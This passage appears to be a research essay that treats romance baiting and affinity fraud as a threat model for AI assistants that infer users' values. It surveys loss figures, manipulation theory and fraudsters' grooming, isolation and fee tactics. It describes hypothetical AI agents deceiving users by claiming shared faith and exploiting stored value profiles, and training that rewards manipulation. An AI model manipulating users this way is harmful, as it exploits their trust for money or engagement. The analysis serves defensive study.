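# Romance fraud and affinity scams as a threat model for conversational agents that know their users' values

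## Romance fraud, affinity fraud and assistants that track a user's values

In romance fraud, an offender uses a false romantic or close personal relationship to obtain money or other benefits. Affinity fraud, usually an investment scheme, spreads through the trust among members of a religious, ethnic, professional or other group. In both, the offender learns what people care about and appears to share it, until the victims agree to a request they would refuse from a stranger. Conversational AI systems with memory can also learn what their users care about, usually to give answers that suit them. Such a system could in principle use that knowledge against its user, because a criminal runs it, because the company that deploys it profits, or because its training happened to reward the behaviour.

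### How the frauds differ

In the most familiar kind of romance fraud, the offender invents a problem and asks for money to solve it. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, mentions trouble with visas, health or flight tickets in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. Offenders tend to ask repeatedly. The Associated Press reported that one man would apologise to Jean Booth and then ask her for money again, after which she would pull into a car park in suburban Virginia and cry.

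Romance baiting is romance fraud that leads to a fake investment, so the offender seems to be doing the victim a favour. Someone the victim met on a dating application recommends a cryptocurrency platform. The platform displays invented profits, and when the victim tries to withdraw the money, the platform charges taxes and fees, which the offender also keeps. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes this pattern. The older name, "pig butchering", comes from offenders' talk of fattening victims up. INTERPOL (2024) called for "romance baiting" instead because the older term stigmatises victims.

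An affinity fraudster works on a group whose members already trust one another. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) says in its guidance page *Affinity Fraud* that the promoter often belongs to the group or pretends to. Many of the schemes are Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money. In one case the SEC alleged that a son and father-in-law touted their faith to church members in a $20 million offering fraud. The SEC notes elsewhere that the respected members who recommend such a scheme are often victims of it themselves.

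### Reported losses

Two American and two British bodies have published romance fraud figures for 2025. The FBI counts complaints. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, collects reports from the public and other organisations, and summarised them in a consumer alert (FTC, 2026). In Britain, the City of London Police's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply* gives totals for victims' reports to the police, while UK Finance counts cases that banks and payment firms have recorded.

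| Source | What it counts | Cases, 2025 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints of "confidence/romance" fraud | 23,159 | $929 million |
| FTC | Reports of romance scams | 55,604 in the first nine months | $1.48 billion |
| City of London Police | Victims' reports to the national fraud service | 10,784 | £102 million |
| UK Finance | Payments that victims authorised themselves | 6,335 | £39.2 million |

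The FTC's alert gives total losses as "$1.48 million", which must be a typo for billion, because losses from January to September alone exceeded $1.16 billion. That figure and the nine-month count of reports come from Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion*. The alert's figure of $2,020 lost per person makes sense only as a median. In the third quarter, about 11,200 people reported losing $398 million, an average of roughly $35,500 each, while the median was $2,218, so a minority of very large losses accounts for most of the money.

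The totals measure different things, and the two American ones overlap because the FTC's database includes some of the FBI's complaints. The FBI's category also covers scammers who pose as family members or friends, such as a caller pretending to be a grandchild in trouble. But it may leave out some romance scams, because each complaint has only one crime type. A victim of romance baiting who complains about a fake trading platform may be counted under investment fraud. The FBI put losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud at $7.2 billion in 2025 and lists dating apps among the places where it begins. The published figures do not show how much of that sum was lost to scams that started with a false relationship.

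A similar problem helps to explain the gap between the British totals. UK Finance counts investment scams, which had losses of £221.5 million, as a separate category, but police say that romance fraud often involves a fake investment. In the UK Finance data, romance scam victims made an average of 9.7 payments per case, more than for any of the other seven types of scam it tracks, and recovered 67% of their losses.

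Losses rose by 22% in the FTC's count and 23% in UK Finance's, and by 38% in the FBI's, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. Reports to the British police rose by 29%, which the police attribute partly to greater awareness and confidence in reporting.

There is no comparable number for affinity fraud. The FBI has no category for it, and its definition of investment fraud includes Ponzi and pyramid schemes whether or not they spread through a church or a professional network. Evidence of the extent of affinity fraud comes from individual cases.

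Most fraud victims never report it. In a report on older consumers, the FTC (2025) cites survey research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Most of those losses were small. Another study compared customer records from nine FTC enforcement cases with the complaints on file, and found that 2.0% of victims reported where the average loss was under $1,000 and 6.7% where it was higher. The FTC applied those rates to the $12.8 billion of fraud of all kinds reported in 2024 and estimated total losses of $195.9 billion. Scaling up romance fraud in the same way would be unwise, because none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and people who lose that much may report far more often than people who lose $200. For older adults, the FTC's estimates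 range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the assumptions.

The official figures are even less reliable on AI's role. The FBI recorded 626 romance complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $19 million, about 2% of the category. These figures include only cases where the complainant noticed AI. Anthropic, an AI developer, reported in September 2026 that one operation had used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people on fake dating apps, and those people had little way of telling that they were talking to AI.

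### Values and value-aware agents

A value is something a person considers important in life, such as faith, family duty or independence. Computer scientists who study values mostly borrow their lists from psychology. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names two sources, Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values and Jonathan Haidt's Moral Foundations Theory. It also notes a rival approach, value sensitive design, which treats values as open-ended and has the people affected name them in each new domain.

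A preference is narrower than a value and often temporary. Someone may prefer short answers or morning flights without thinking either important. Values hold across situations and help explain many preferences, and their stability makes them attractive to engineers. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds its profiles from Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which people rate how closely they resemble short character sketches. In Schwartz's theory, people across cultures largely share the same structure of values, but individuals differ in the priority they give each one. A value profile, the stored or inferred description of what a user values, can therefore be as compact as a set of weights. *VISTA* (2026) estimates one from a few survey answers and uses it to steer a language model's replies. A questionnaire may not be necessary. *AI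 and My Values* (2026) studies how well people think a language model can extract their values from casual conversation.

Vulnerabilities such as loneliness, bereavement and debt make a person easier to harm, and few people would want to keep them. A widower may be lonely, believe he has a duty to provide for his grandchildren, and prefer to talk in the evenings. A fraudster can use the preference to choose when to write, the loneliness to make contact welcome, and the sense of duty to give the widower a reason to invest. A safeguard that checks only for signs of distress would miss the sense of duty, which is not a weakness.

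In research, "value-aware" already means more than knowing a user's values. *Value Awareness*, from the European project VALAWAI, defines value-aware AI as a system that can capture the relevant human value system, understand it, abide by it, and explain behaviour in terms of it. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, likewise makes alignment with human values one of three pillars, alongside learning and representing them. On either account, an agent that reads a user's values accurately in order to defraud that user is not value-aware.

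A threat model should not require a value-aware agent to have good intentions, because that would exclude the harmful cases. *Awareness in robotics* (2024) comes closer to a suitable definition. It describes a system that represents the values relevant to a situation and uses them to make or recommend decisions and to justify them. Here, a value-aware agent is a conversational AI that forms a representation of what its user values and uses it to shape what it says, regardless of its intentions. The engineering is the same for good and bad purposes. For example, one component of the framework in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* identifies which values in a user's profile bear most on a given query, which both a conscientious adviser and a fraudster choosing an appeal need to know.

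### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Drawing on someone's values is not in itself wrong. Persuasion gives people reasons they can assess, and good reasons often refer to what the listener considers important. Manipulation influences people by deliberately causing them to believe something false (deception) or by bypassing their judgement.

An assistant that knows faith is central to a user's life could persuade her to donate to a charity by telling her that the charity belongs to her denomination and showing her the accounts. If it claimed to share her faith to win the donation, it would be deceiving her. It could also bring up her late mother's devotion when she hesitates, which would bypass her judgement even if every word were true.

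*Manipulative Actions*, a 1996 article by the philosopher Robert Noggle, gives an account of what these wrongs have in common. Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. A belief should be true, for example, and fear should be in proportion to the danger. Manipulating people means trying to move their levers away from those settings. The ideals that count are the influencer's own, so a preacher who frightens a congregation about a hell he believes in does not manipulate them. The account clearly covers the romance fraudster, who wants the victim to love a person the fraudster knows to be invented. It applies less clearly to a firm that sincerely thinks its overpriced product is good for everyone. It may not settle whether a language model manipulates its user, since it is unclear whether the model has any view of what the user ought to feel.

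Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues took up this difficulty in their 2023 paper *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They found that definitions of manipulation turn on four factors:

- **Incentives:** whether the system's objective rewards it for changing the person.
- **Intent:** whether it behaves as if it were pursuing that change, which an observer can judge without deciding whether it has a mind.
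- **Covertness:** whether the person is unaware of the influence or of how it works.
- **Harm:** whether the person ends up worse off.

Their own definition requires incentive, intent and covertness, but not harm. It can therefore cover a system whose makers meant no manipulation, which is difficult under Noggle's account. It excludes an open guilt trip, although Noggle would count that as manipulation if the speaker thought the guilt undeserved. For value-aware agents, covertness will often be the hard factor to judge. A user may know that an assistant remembers past conversations but not that it used those memories to decide how to word a recommendation.

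### Three ways a value-aware agent could do harm

A threat model describes who might cause harm, what steps and resources they would use, and where those steps can be interrupted. These details differ so much between a criminal's agent, a company's agent and an agent with a fault in its training that a single threat model covering all three would be misleading.

| | Agent run by a fraudster | Agent steered by an operator's commercial interest | Agent whose training rewarded manipulation |
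|---|---|---|---|
| Who | A criminal who intends the harm | A lawful firm that wants sales or longer use | A developer who did not intend it |
| Steps | Learn values, pretend to share them, ask for money | Infer values in ordinary use, present the firm's offer in those terms | Users approve of certain replies, and training makes such replies more common |
| Resources | False identities, access to a model, a way to receive payments | Long memory, the user's existing trust, control of the agent's instructions | Large amounts of user feedback |
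| Where to interrupt | Dating and social platforms, AI providers, banks | Audits of instructions, disclosure, limits on using profiles to sell | Choice of reward, tests before release, monitoring afterwards |

When a fraudster runs the agent, the intent to defraud is clear. The threat model has to specify which steps the agent performs and which people still perform, since a bank can stop a payment without knowing who or what wrote the messages. It also has to specify how the agent gets its information. According to the FTC, romance scammers on social media often fit their pitch to what a person's profile shows, so tailoring doesn't require a long acquaintance.

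An operator, the firm that deploys an agent and sets its instructions, need not lie about who it is or break any law. This can make manipulation hard to distinguish from good service. A Muslim user who asks about savings may welcome a suggestion of a fund compatible with Islamic law. The same suggestion looks more like manipulation if the operator earns a commission on that fund and the assistant doesn't mention a cheaper one that also complies. A threat model for this case must therefore state what the operator gains, what the user knows about that gain, and what the agent would have recommended without it. The loss figures above would not include this harm, because the customer receives a real product and has no fraud to report.

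When manipulation arises from training, the threat model must specify the reward, because there is no motive to uncover. That means stating what the developer measured, such as approval, time spent or purchases, and which users respond to manipulative replies in ways that raise the score. The evidence has to come from how the agent behaves towards different people. The user may lose money, but the harm could also be hours of use or a decision they would not otherwise have made.

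A company can move from this last case into commercial steering without changing any code. Suppose it trains an assistant to maximise the time users spend with it, and later learns that the assistant keeps devout users by claiming to share their faith. Nobody intended this at first, but if the company then leaves the assistant as it is, the manipulation has become part of how it makes money.

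## How fraudsters find out what a target values

Most of the evidence on how fraudsters gather personal information comes from romance baiting, because criminal syndicates run it as an industry, with training documents and large workforces. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had survived being trafficked into compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. The researchers made no recordings for safety reasons, so the study relies on their notes of what people remembered and were willing to tell them.

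Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, analysed 26 scam manuals from public, mostly Chinese-language Telegram channels. The manuals show what trainers wanted workers to do, though nobody knows who wrote them or how widely they circulated. For *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) set up social media accounts for 37 invented people, waited for strangers to write, and had a language model reply under human supervision. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and the system held conversations with 568 of them.

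### Making contact

Fraudsters look for targets in many places. Acharya and Holz (2024) collected 2,570 victims' accounts for *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*. The 1,593 accounts that described the first contact mentioned 16 platforms in total. Some syndicates build databases of potential victims or buy them from brokers. They can also pay for advertisements aimed at people with particular interests.

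At this point the worker usually knows very little about the person. Many opening messages are written as if meant for someone else, which requires no knowledge of the recipient. According to Pixel Envy's *Secrets of a Scam Compound*, one compound worker whose story WIRED reported sent hundreds of introductory messages every night. Thousands of fraudsters approached the decoy accounts run by Spokoyny and colleagues, though these accounts mostly liked and reposted trending content that the researchers had not deliberately matched to each invented person. An affinity fraudster starts out knowing more, because membership of a congregation or a profession suggests what someone values.

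Once a conversation has started, fraudsters can use the target's public profile to keep it going. One manual tells workers to comment on a photograph or post instead of sending a generic greeting. Oak and Shafiq (2025) interviewed 26 victims for *Hello, is this Anna?*. The victims described profiles built around shared interests, and said new acquaintances agreed with them about politics and lifestyle.

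### Questions and confidences

Once a target replies, fraudsters start asking questions. A Malaysian survivor who had worked in Myawaddy, Myanmar, told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to obtain "key information" in the first few conversations: the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether to continue, and workers labelled the target accordingly. Asyalı and colleagues found a shorter list in nearly all the manuals that cover the whole scam: age, occupation, marital status, home ownership and vehicles. Fraudsters asked the decoys about much the same things and made small talk about hobbies, the weather and politics.

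A string of questions can feel like an interrogation, so workers learn from the manuals to answer each question themselves before asking another, and to offer confidences of their own. Asyalı and colleagues connect this advice with social penetration theory, which holds that relationships deepen as two people gradually reveal more private things to each other. One of the manuals includes the theory's usual image, an onion with many layers. The confidences are invented. A worker might describe a painful break-up to invite a similar story from the target and to seem serious about relationships. Victims told Oak and Shafiq that scammers had invented hardships of this kind.

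Questions about values come late. One manual encourages workers to find out the target's dream, but only after the conversation has warmed up, because people don't share such things with a stranger. Gressel and colleagues reproduce a victim's messages in which a fraudster posing as a woman asked him what his dream was. He answered that he wanted to raise a family with someone he loved, and the fraudster claimed to want the same and said she hoped he was the right man.

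Other people in the organisation need access to the target's answers, because the worker who builds the relationship rarely takes the money. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic handovers. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made contact and built trust. The remaining 13% persuaded victims to invest, managed the operation, laundered the proceeds and ran the technology. The 87% figure comes from that single division, although the paper's abstract applies it to scam labour in general. One worker described transferring the account to another team once the relationship seemed fairly stable. The new team would presumably inherit the whole conversation, which is a much fuller record than a label.

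### Whom fraudsters keep

Gressel and colleagues found that workers screened targets for wealth and susceptibility to manipulation. They judged wealth from a person's occupation, lifestyle and assets. They looked for susceptibility in loneliness, eagerness for connection, quick replies and a lack of scepticism. Workers dropped people who had limited means, replied rarely, kept expressing doubts or never warmed to them.

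Fraudsters also tried to avoid people who could not be victims. They requested a selfie in about a fifth of the decoy conversations, often to check that the target was real. Some used "alaye", a codeword that Nigerian scammers use to recognise one another and avoid wasting time on a fellow fraudster.

None of these criteria concerns values. In the manuals' list, occupation, home ownership and vehicles indicate wealth, and marital status indicates whether the target might want a partner. The longer list from Myawaddy includes family background and hobbies, which can hint at values. Someone who mentions moving home to care for a parent reveals a sense of family duty, while a mention of golf probably reveals only a preference and perhaps an income level.

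Fraudsters seem to rely most on information about money when choosing whom to pursue, and on loneliness and trust when deciding whom to keep. Values become more useful during grooming, when a fraudster builds trust and dependence before asking for money. Gressel and colleagues report that workers mirrored their targets' interests and values over weeks or months. When a target does not respond to romance, some manuals recommend talking about children and family life instead. Even then, their writers tend to turn a target's hopes into things that cost money. If a target dreams of buying a Honda, one manual recommends encouraging them to want a Mercedes or a Porsche.

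Some workers' training came closer to the study of values. The Malaysian survivor remembered lessons on providing "emotional value" and "something about" the Enneagram, a popular scheme that sorts people into nine personality types by what supposedly drives them. This one vague recollection is weak evidence that anyone applied the scheme to real targets.

Measuring how often fraudsters appeal to values is difficult. Spokoyny and colleagues used a language model to classify the trust-building techniques in their transcripts, and found claims of common ground or shared identity in 78.5% of conversations and attempts to be liked in 95.7%. But common ground could include a shared taste in music as well as a shared faith. The study also couldn't test whether fraudsters prefer lonely people, because the researchers had instructed the decoys to seem lonely and trusting in every conversation.

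Victims put less emphasis on values in their own accounts. Acharya and Holz found that the five most common ways of building a relationship were friendship, romance, trust, commitment and promises of a future together. But if a fraudster appeared to share a victim's values, the victim might well describe them simply as a friend.

### Screening as a cost problem

Fraudsters drop people because conversation takes time. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) analysed this problem for emails that promise a share of a fortune in return for an upfront payment. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies takes up the fraudster's time. Herley uses the term "false positives" for people who reply but later realise that it is a scam, because the fraudster spends effort on them and gains nothing.

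Herley argued that an outlandish email helps the fraudster because the few people who reply to it are more likely to pay. Many people associate Nigeria with scams, so a story about stolen millions there puts off almost everyone who would have become suspicious later. A more plausible email would attract more replies from people who would eventually pay, but also so many from people who wouldn't that profits would fall.

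Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails made money. It suggests that beginners may copy the Nigerian format because it is easy to use and familiar, while a smaller number of more profitable emails tell other stories. This objection weakens Herley's explanation of why scammers mention Nigeria, but it doesn't affect the underlying point that a fraudster with limited time has to choose whom to pursue.

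In its simplest form, a target is worth pursuing when

p × G > C

where p is the chance that the target pays, G is the amount the fraudster expects to take from someone who does, and C is the cost of grooming. Herley counts the gain after costs, so his own version compares p × (G − C) with (1 − p) × C. Multiplying out and cancelling p × C from both sides gives the same rule.

To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose that grooming someone costs $200 and a victim loses $20,000 on average. The fraudster should then drop anyone whose chance of paying is below 1%, which is $200 divided by $20,000. If the cost falls to $20, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A cautious person with a 1 in 500 chance of paying would bring in $40 on average, so the fraudster would lose $160 at the higher cost and make $20 at the lower one.

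When attempts become cheaper, the number of additional people worth pursuing depends on how well the fraudster can tell likely victims from everyone else. In one of Herley's examples, 1% of the population would pay if pursued, and a successful fraud yields a net gain of nine times the cost of an attempt. Given one person who would pay and one who would not, the fraudster can tell which is which 90% of the time. The most profitable strategy is to pursue only 1.6% of the population, which reaches 34% of those who would pay. Suppose the cost of an attempt falls by nine-tenths, while victims lose the same amount and the fraudster gets no better at judging people. By Herley's formulas, the most profitable strategy would then be to pursue about 19% of the population, which would reach 82% of those who would pay.

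The same rule helps explain why workers ask about money before dreams. Wealth raises G, while loneliness and credulity raise p. Herley stresses that rich people are not necessarily good targets, because the fraudster must also be able to get the money out of them. Knowing someone's values can also raise p, since it helps the fraudster seem like a suitable partner and present the investment as a way to provide for a family. But learning those values takes many messages, which raises C, so it makes sense to do this only with people who have already passed the check for money. If an AI agent could hold those conversations and keep C low, fraudsters would have less reason to wait.

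Romance baiting begins with a message that is supposed to seem plausible, such as a misdirected text or a comment about a shared interest, so it doesn't drive away sceptics in the way Herley's emails do. Spokoyny and colleagues think that the people who answer such messages are probably more vulnerable than average, in which case the opening message already filters out some poor targets. The fraudster uses early questions to filter out the others. This takes more work per reply than an absurd email, but the work is worthwhile for a fraudster who hopes to take someone's savings.

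The calculation also changes as the conversation goes on, and someone who would have been a poor prospect on the first day may be a good one after two months. One victim told Gressel and colleagues about refusing to invest for a long time and saying clearly that it seemed risky. Workers were supposed to drop people with persistent doubts, yet this fraudster praised the victim's caution, apologised for causing any discomfort and carried on. Most of the grooming was already done, so the fraudster only had to weigh the possible gain against the remaining effort.

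### How well fraudsters know their targets

Many workers in the compounds manage dozens of conversations at once, so they can't study each person closely. Much of their work is copying and pasting from scripts. The worker in WIRED's story leaked dozens of guides and scripts, according to Online Journalism Awards' *He leaked the secrets of a Southeast Asian scam compound*.

Even the more personal messages can be superficial. One decoy was a baseball fan from Baltimore, and a fraudster responded with news about the Baltimore Ravens, an American football team. When another decoy mentioned going to bed by 23:00, the fraudster claimed to go to bed at around 23:30. A fraudster needs only the last few messages to mirror a target in this way.

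Fraudsters can also appear to share someone's values without learning what they are. The manuals describe personas who are kind, charitable and devoted to their parents, and workers adopt these traits before they know anything about the target. Most people admire such qualities, so the persona will seem to have something important in common with them. The details that workers adjust are often demographic. In one manual, the persona can be unmarried, divorced or widowed, depending on the target's age and circumstances.

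This approach has limits. A generic display of family loyalty may do little for someone who mainly values independence, and a worker following a script may not notice the mismatch. Many conversations also end before the fraudster can learn much. Conversations with the decoys averaged 44 messages over about eight days, although the longest reached 487.

A long conversation contains far more about a person than any worker would write down. Someone who has replied every day for two months has probably talked about their parents, their regrets and what they want for their children. A worker with dozens of other chats has little time to reread all of it, but software can process it in seconds. In interviews from late 2024 into 2025, insiders said workers routinely pasted a target's latest messages, or the entire conversation, into ChatGPT to draft their replies.

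## How romance fraud turns trust into payments

A fraudster may know a target well but earns nothing until the target pays. The fraudster therefore needs the victim's trust, enough that the victim will agree to requests they would refuse from a stranger. Researchers have used interviews, training manuals and real messages to work out how fraudsters create and exploit this trust.

### The stages of the fraud

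Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, interviewed 20 people who had believed in a false partner they met online. Sixteen had lost money, in amounts from £300 to £240,000. Her model has seven stages:

1. Someone goes online hoping to find an ideal partner.
2. The fraudster presents a profile that seems ideal. False men were often widowed professionals or army officers with a child. False women were usually young, attractive and poor.
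3. The fraudster grooms the victim through frequent messages, and may finish by asking for a gift.
4. The "sting" begins, with either a small request or a sudden crisis. If the victim refuses, the fraudster goes back to grooming.
5. New crises or small requests follow until the victim runs out of money, leaves or learns the truth.
6. In a few cases, a fraudster who has taken all the money persuades the victim to perform sexual acts on a webcam.
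7. The victim returns to the same fraud or falls for another.

In *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam*, Whitty (2015) added 200 posts from a support website and an interview with a specialist officer from Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency. This version has five stages: profile, grooming, sting, sexual abuse and revelation, when the victim discovers the fraud. The sting took four forms. Most often, fraudsters made small requests that led up to a crisis. Some started with the crisis, some asked for less after a refusal, and others only asked for small sums, often for a couple of years.

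Gressel and colleagues divide romance baiting into three stages: hook (contact and screening), line (trust-building) and sinker (taking the money). Asyalı and colleagues use the cruder terms hunting, raising and killing. In *The Language of Romance Crimes*, Carter (2024) analysed 71 extracts from 30 real romance frauds and divided them into romance, transition, finance and post-romance.

| Phase | Whitty, 2013 | Whitty, 2015 | Gressel and colleagues | Asyalı and colleagues | Carter |
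|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | Hope for an ideal partner | – | – | – | – |
| Contact | Ideal profile | Profile | Hook | Hunting | Romance |
| Building trust | Grooming | Grooming | Line | Raising | Romance, transition |
| Taking money | Sting, continuation | Sting | Sinker | Killing | Finance |
| Afterwards | Sexual abuse, re-victimisation | Sexual abuse, revelation | – | – | Post-romance |

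All five include contact, trust-building and taking money, but so do scams in general. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scams of many kinds as a "ping" (contact), a "zing" (strong emotion) and a "sting" (payment), and notes that the first two can arrive in a single message. Romance fraud differs mainly in that the middle phase lasts for weeks or months.

The evidence behind these models is fairly limited. *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* (Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues, 2023) found only 26 empirical studies published between 2000 and 2021. All the research on victims came from the Global North, except for data from Malaysia. The order of the stages is therefore better established than how often each one occurs.

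### Shared beliefs and a shared future

During grooming, fraudsters often claim to share a victim's beliefs. Some of Whitty's participants described profiles of Christians looking for an honest partner. In the messages Carter studied, one fraudster calls himself God-fearing and thanks God for bringing the couple together. A religious victim may feel the relationship was meant to be, and Carter points out that anyone who then questions it seems to be questioning God's will.

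Fraudsters also describe an ideal partner who is loyal, generous and willing to take risks for love, then praise the victim for having these qualities. Carter calls this "scripting". The praise feels like flattery at first, but the fraudster can later hold the victim to it. A fraudster called Stuart wrote early on that he and the victim would always be there for each other. When she refused to send money, he reminded her of this as if it had been her promise. The tactic depends on the victim's own values, since someone who didn't care about loyalty would have no reason to feel guilty.

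Promises of a shared future connect the relationship to money. A woman Whitty calls Fiona had been in contact with a fraudster for about a month. He asked what she wanted to do with her life, and she said she wanted to live in France. He asked how much money she had, then said he would like to marry her, match the sum and move there with her. She remembered "walking on air". His first request was a plea for help on a messaging service, and she sent more than £90,000 over a weekend. (Whitty's 2015 paper gives about £70,000 for what seems to be the same case.)

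The manuals for romance baiting describe a similar approach. Once the relationship seems secure, workers should "create a dream" with the target, such as a house together or a good school for their future children. Asyalı and colleagues explain this with interdependence theory, which holds that partners start to think as "we" and find it harder to leave as their plans become more intertwined.

That theory is one of seven in their unified stage model, which they chose from 38 candidates by comparing each with the tactics in the manuals. The model rates how fully each theory applies at each stage:

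- **Hunting:** two theories of communication apply most fully, social penetration theory and impression management theory, which concerns how people shape the way others see them.
- **Raising:** interdependence theory applies fully, as do attachment theory, which says that people bond with those who are reliably available, and Sternberg's theory that love consists of intimacy, passion and commitment.
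- **Killing:** two theories of motivation apply most fully. Maslow's hierarchy runs from safety and belonging up to esteem and self-fulfilment. Self-determination theory says that people need to feel autonomous, capable and connected to others.

These ideas appear in some manuals. One cites Maslow as the source of its conversation skills, and another defines a perfect relationship as passion, intimacy and commitment. That makes the model more plausible, but the ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tested them against real conversations. The theories also describe needs that everyone supposedly has, whereas people differ in how they rank their values. They help explain why one script works on many people, but not why one victim responds to an appeal to faith and another to an appeal to independence.

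### Isolation

Fraudsters usually try to move the conversation from a dating site to a private messaging app. Gressel and colleagues report that workers in scam compounds present this as a matter of privacy. The move also puts the target beyond the platform's safeguards and allows contact at any hour. One couple in Carter's collection messaged each other more than 88,000 times in eleven months, or about 260 times a day.

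Such frequent contact leaves victims less time for other people. A woman called Judy told Whitty that she lived for a morning email and an evening chat, and that her children were used to seeing her at the computer. Victims often confided things they had never told anyone, and many found this therapeutic. Whitty draws on Joseph Walther's theory of "hyperpersonal" relationships, in which people online choose what to reveal and their readers use it to imagine an ideal partner. Victims could also reread the messages whenever they liked.

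Fraudsters often introduce secrecy indirectly. In one of Carter's extracts, a man calling himself Emmanuel says he talked confidentially with his cousin about the relationship and adds that "we" don't want people to meddle. He makes secrecy sound like the couple's joint decision. Someone who values loyalty to a partner may then feel disloyal asking a friend for advice.

Later, fear can keep victims from going to the police. Some fraudsters told women that the money they were helping to release was not entirely legal. Others persuaded victims to pass money between bank accounts, which can amount to money laundering.

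### Test requests and crises

The first request is often for something small, such as perfume or a mobile phone. Whitty interprets it as a test of whether the victim is ready to pay. When one woman hesitated, the fraudster sent her red roses, and she became more willing.

People who have agreed to a small request also tend to agree to a larger one, because they want to be consistent. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. In a romance, Whitty adds, the first payment can also feel like a commitment to the relationship. Fraudsters sometimes do the reverse and ask for less after a refusal, though Whitty thinks this is usually a fallback rather than a plan. One man could not afford £2,000 for an airfare, so he sent half.

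The false partner invents a crisis, such as an accident, a sick child or a business that will collapse without cash. Most people believe they should help a loved one in trouble, and a deadline leaves them little time to check the story. One woman who had an hour and a half to send £2,500 arranged an overdraft, ran home for her identity documents and sent the money with half an hour to spare.

Fraudsters increase this sense of duty by giving the victim a family role. In Carter's extracts, they call women they have never met "my wife" or the mother of their children, so refusing to send money seems like neglecting a family. They may also claim to have raised part of the money already, which makes the risk seem shared. A man calling himself Adam said he had found $9,000 and needed a loan for the rest.

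Several women told Whitty versions of a story in which one crisis led to another. A man claiming to be an American soldier in Iraq said he was about to retire, move to Britain and marry the victim, and asked her to look after his bags. A supposed diplomat then rang to say that the seals on the bags were about to expire and that she had about a day to pay roughly £1,000. Next she heard that the money had come too late and that customs officers had found gold and cash in the bags, which she could save by paying about £20,000.

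By then some of the women hoped for a share of the money as well as a marriage. Some travelled to Ghana to sign documents, and armed men held them for days before showing them money or gold. Most went home and kept paying until they had nothing left or the authorities told them about the fraud. The supporting characters also mattered to the victims, and one woman still missed the friendship of "Jim", the invented diplomat.

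### Winnings and fees

Romance baiting appeals to people's ambitions to provide for a family, become a capable investor or gain independence. One manual tells workers to make targets feel lucky to take part. Workers remind targets that the decision is theirs, so those who value independence can feel they are acting on that value.

The early "winnings" make this convincing because victims start with small sums and can often withdraw their first profits as real money. Trying to withdraw money is a sensible way to check an unfamiliar platform, so a cautious person may come away more confident. The manuals also recommend controlled wins and losses, which give targets the impression that they are learning a skill.

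Asyalı and colleagues regard this promise of personal growth as unique to romance baiting, because requests in older romance frauds typically concern a crisis and benefit only the fraudster. The contrast is useful, but Fiona's fraudster also used one of her ambitions, and the women with the diplomatic bags came to expect a profit. In the unified model, attachment stops playing a part once the victim starts investing, whereas it remains central in crisis-based fraud. Some fraudsters there threaten to end the relationship if the victim doesn't pay.

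Once the victim has invested heavily, the platform freezes the account or reports an error, and the fraudsters start demanding fees. In *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, 275 victims mentioned advance fees for withdrawals, with new fees appearing each time. Another 190 mentioned fake customer support staff, and 150 said the fraudster used the romance to press them to invest.

Scammers can also collect fees without offering an investment. OpenAI found a fake dating service, which it named "Date Bait", that charged Indonesian men for increasingly expensive "missions" and then invented final charges. In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah (about $1,200, although OpenAI gives the figure as $12,000) to correct an imaginary data error and promised a bonus in return.

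### Why victims keep paying

Whitty borrows the idea of a near-win from research on gambling. Three lemons and an orange on a slot machine is a loss, but it feels close to a win and encourages another try. Romance fraudsters produce near-wins when they arrange a visit and then report an accident on the way to the airport. A woman called Pam dressed up and took a taxi to meet a man who was supposedly flying home in a wheelchair, but nobody came. In one of Carter's cases, "Camilla" pretended to spend hours waiting for a military flight to see Roger. Her messages grew more distressed, and he ended up comforting her.

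Past payments can also keep victims in the fraud through the sunk cost effect, because stopping would mean accepting that both the money and the relationship are lost. Fraudsters encourage this by describing each request as the last. Nicci MacLeod of the Aston Institute for Forensic Linguistics, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *It's grooming, not gullibility*, calls the final payment a last hurdle that "never ends".

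Whitty's interviews suggest that near-wins and sunk costs matter, but they can't show how much longer these factors made anyone stay. An invented balance can also keep people paying, even if they ignore what they have already spent. Suppose a platform displays $100,000 and demands $5,000 to release it. A victim who thinks there is only a 10% chance of getting the money would value that chance at $10,000, twice the fee. The victim's mistake is believing there is any chance. If the platform then invents another $5,000 fee, the same reasoning supports paying again.

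Other victims found explanations for details that didn't fit. When one noticed that an American general was supposedly flying from Iraq on a Nigerian airline, the fraudster added a Nigerian ambassador to the story.

### Dan and Peggy

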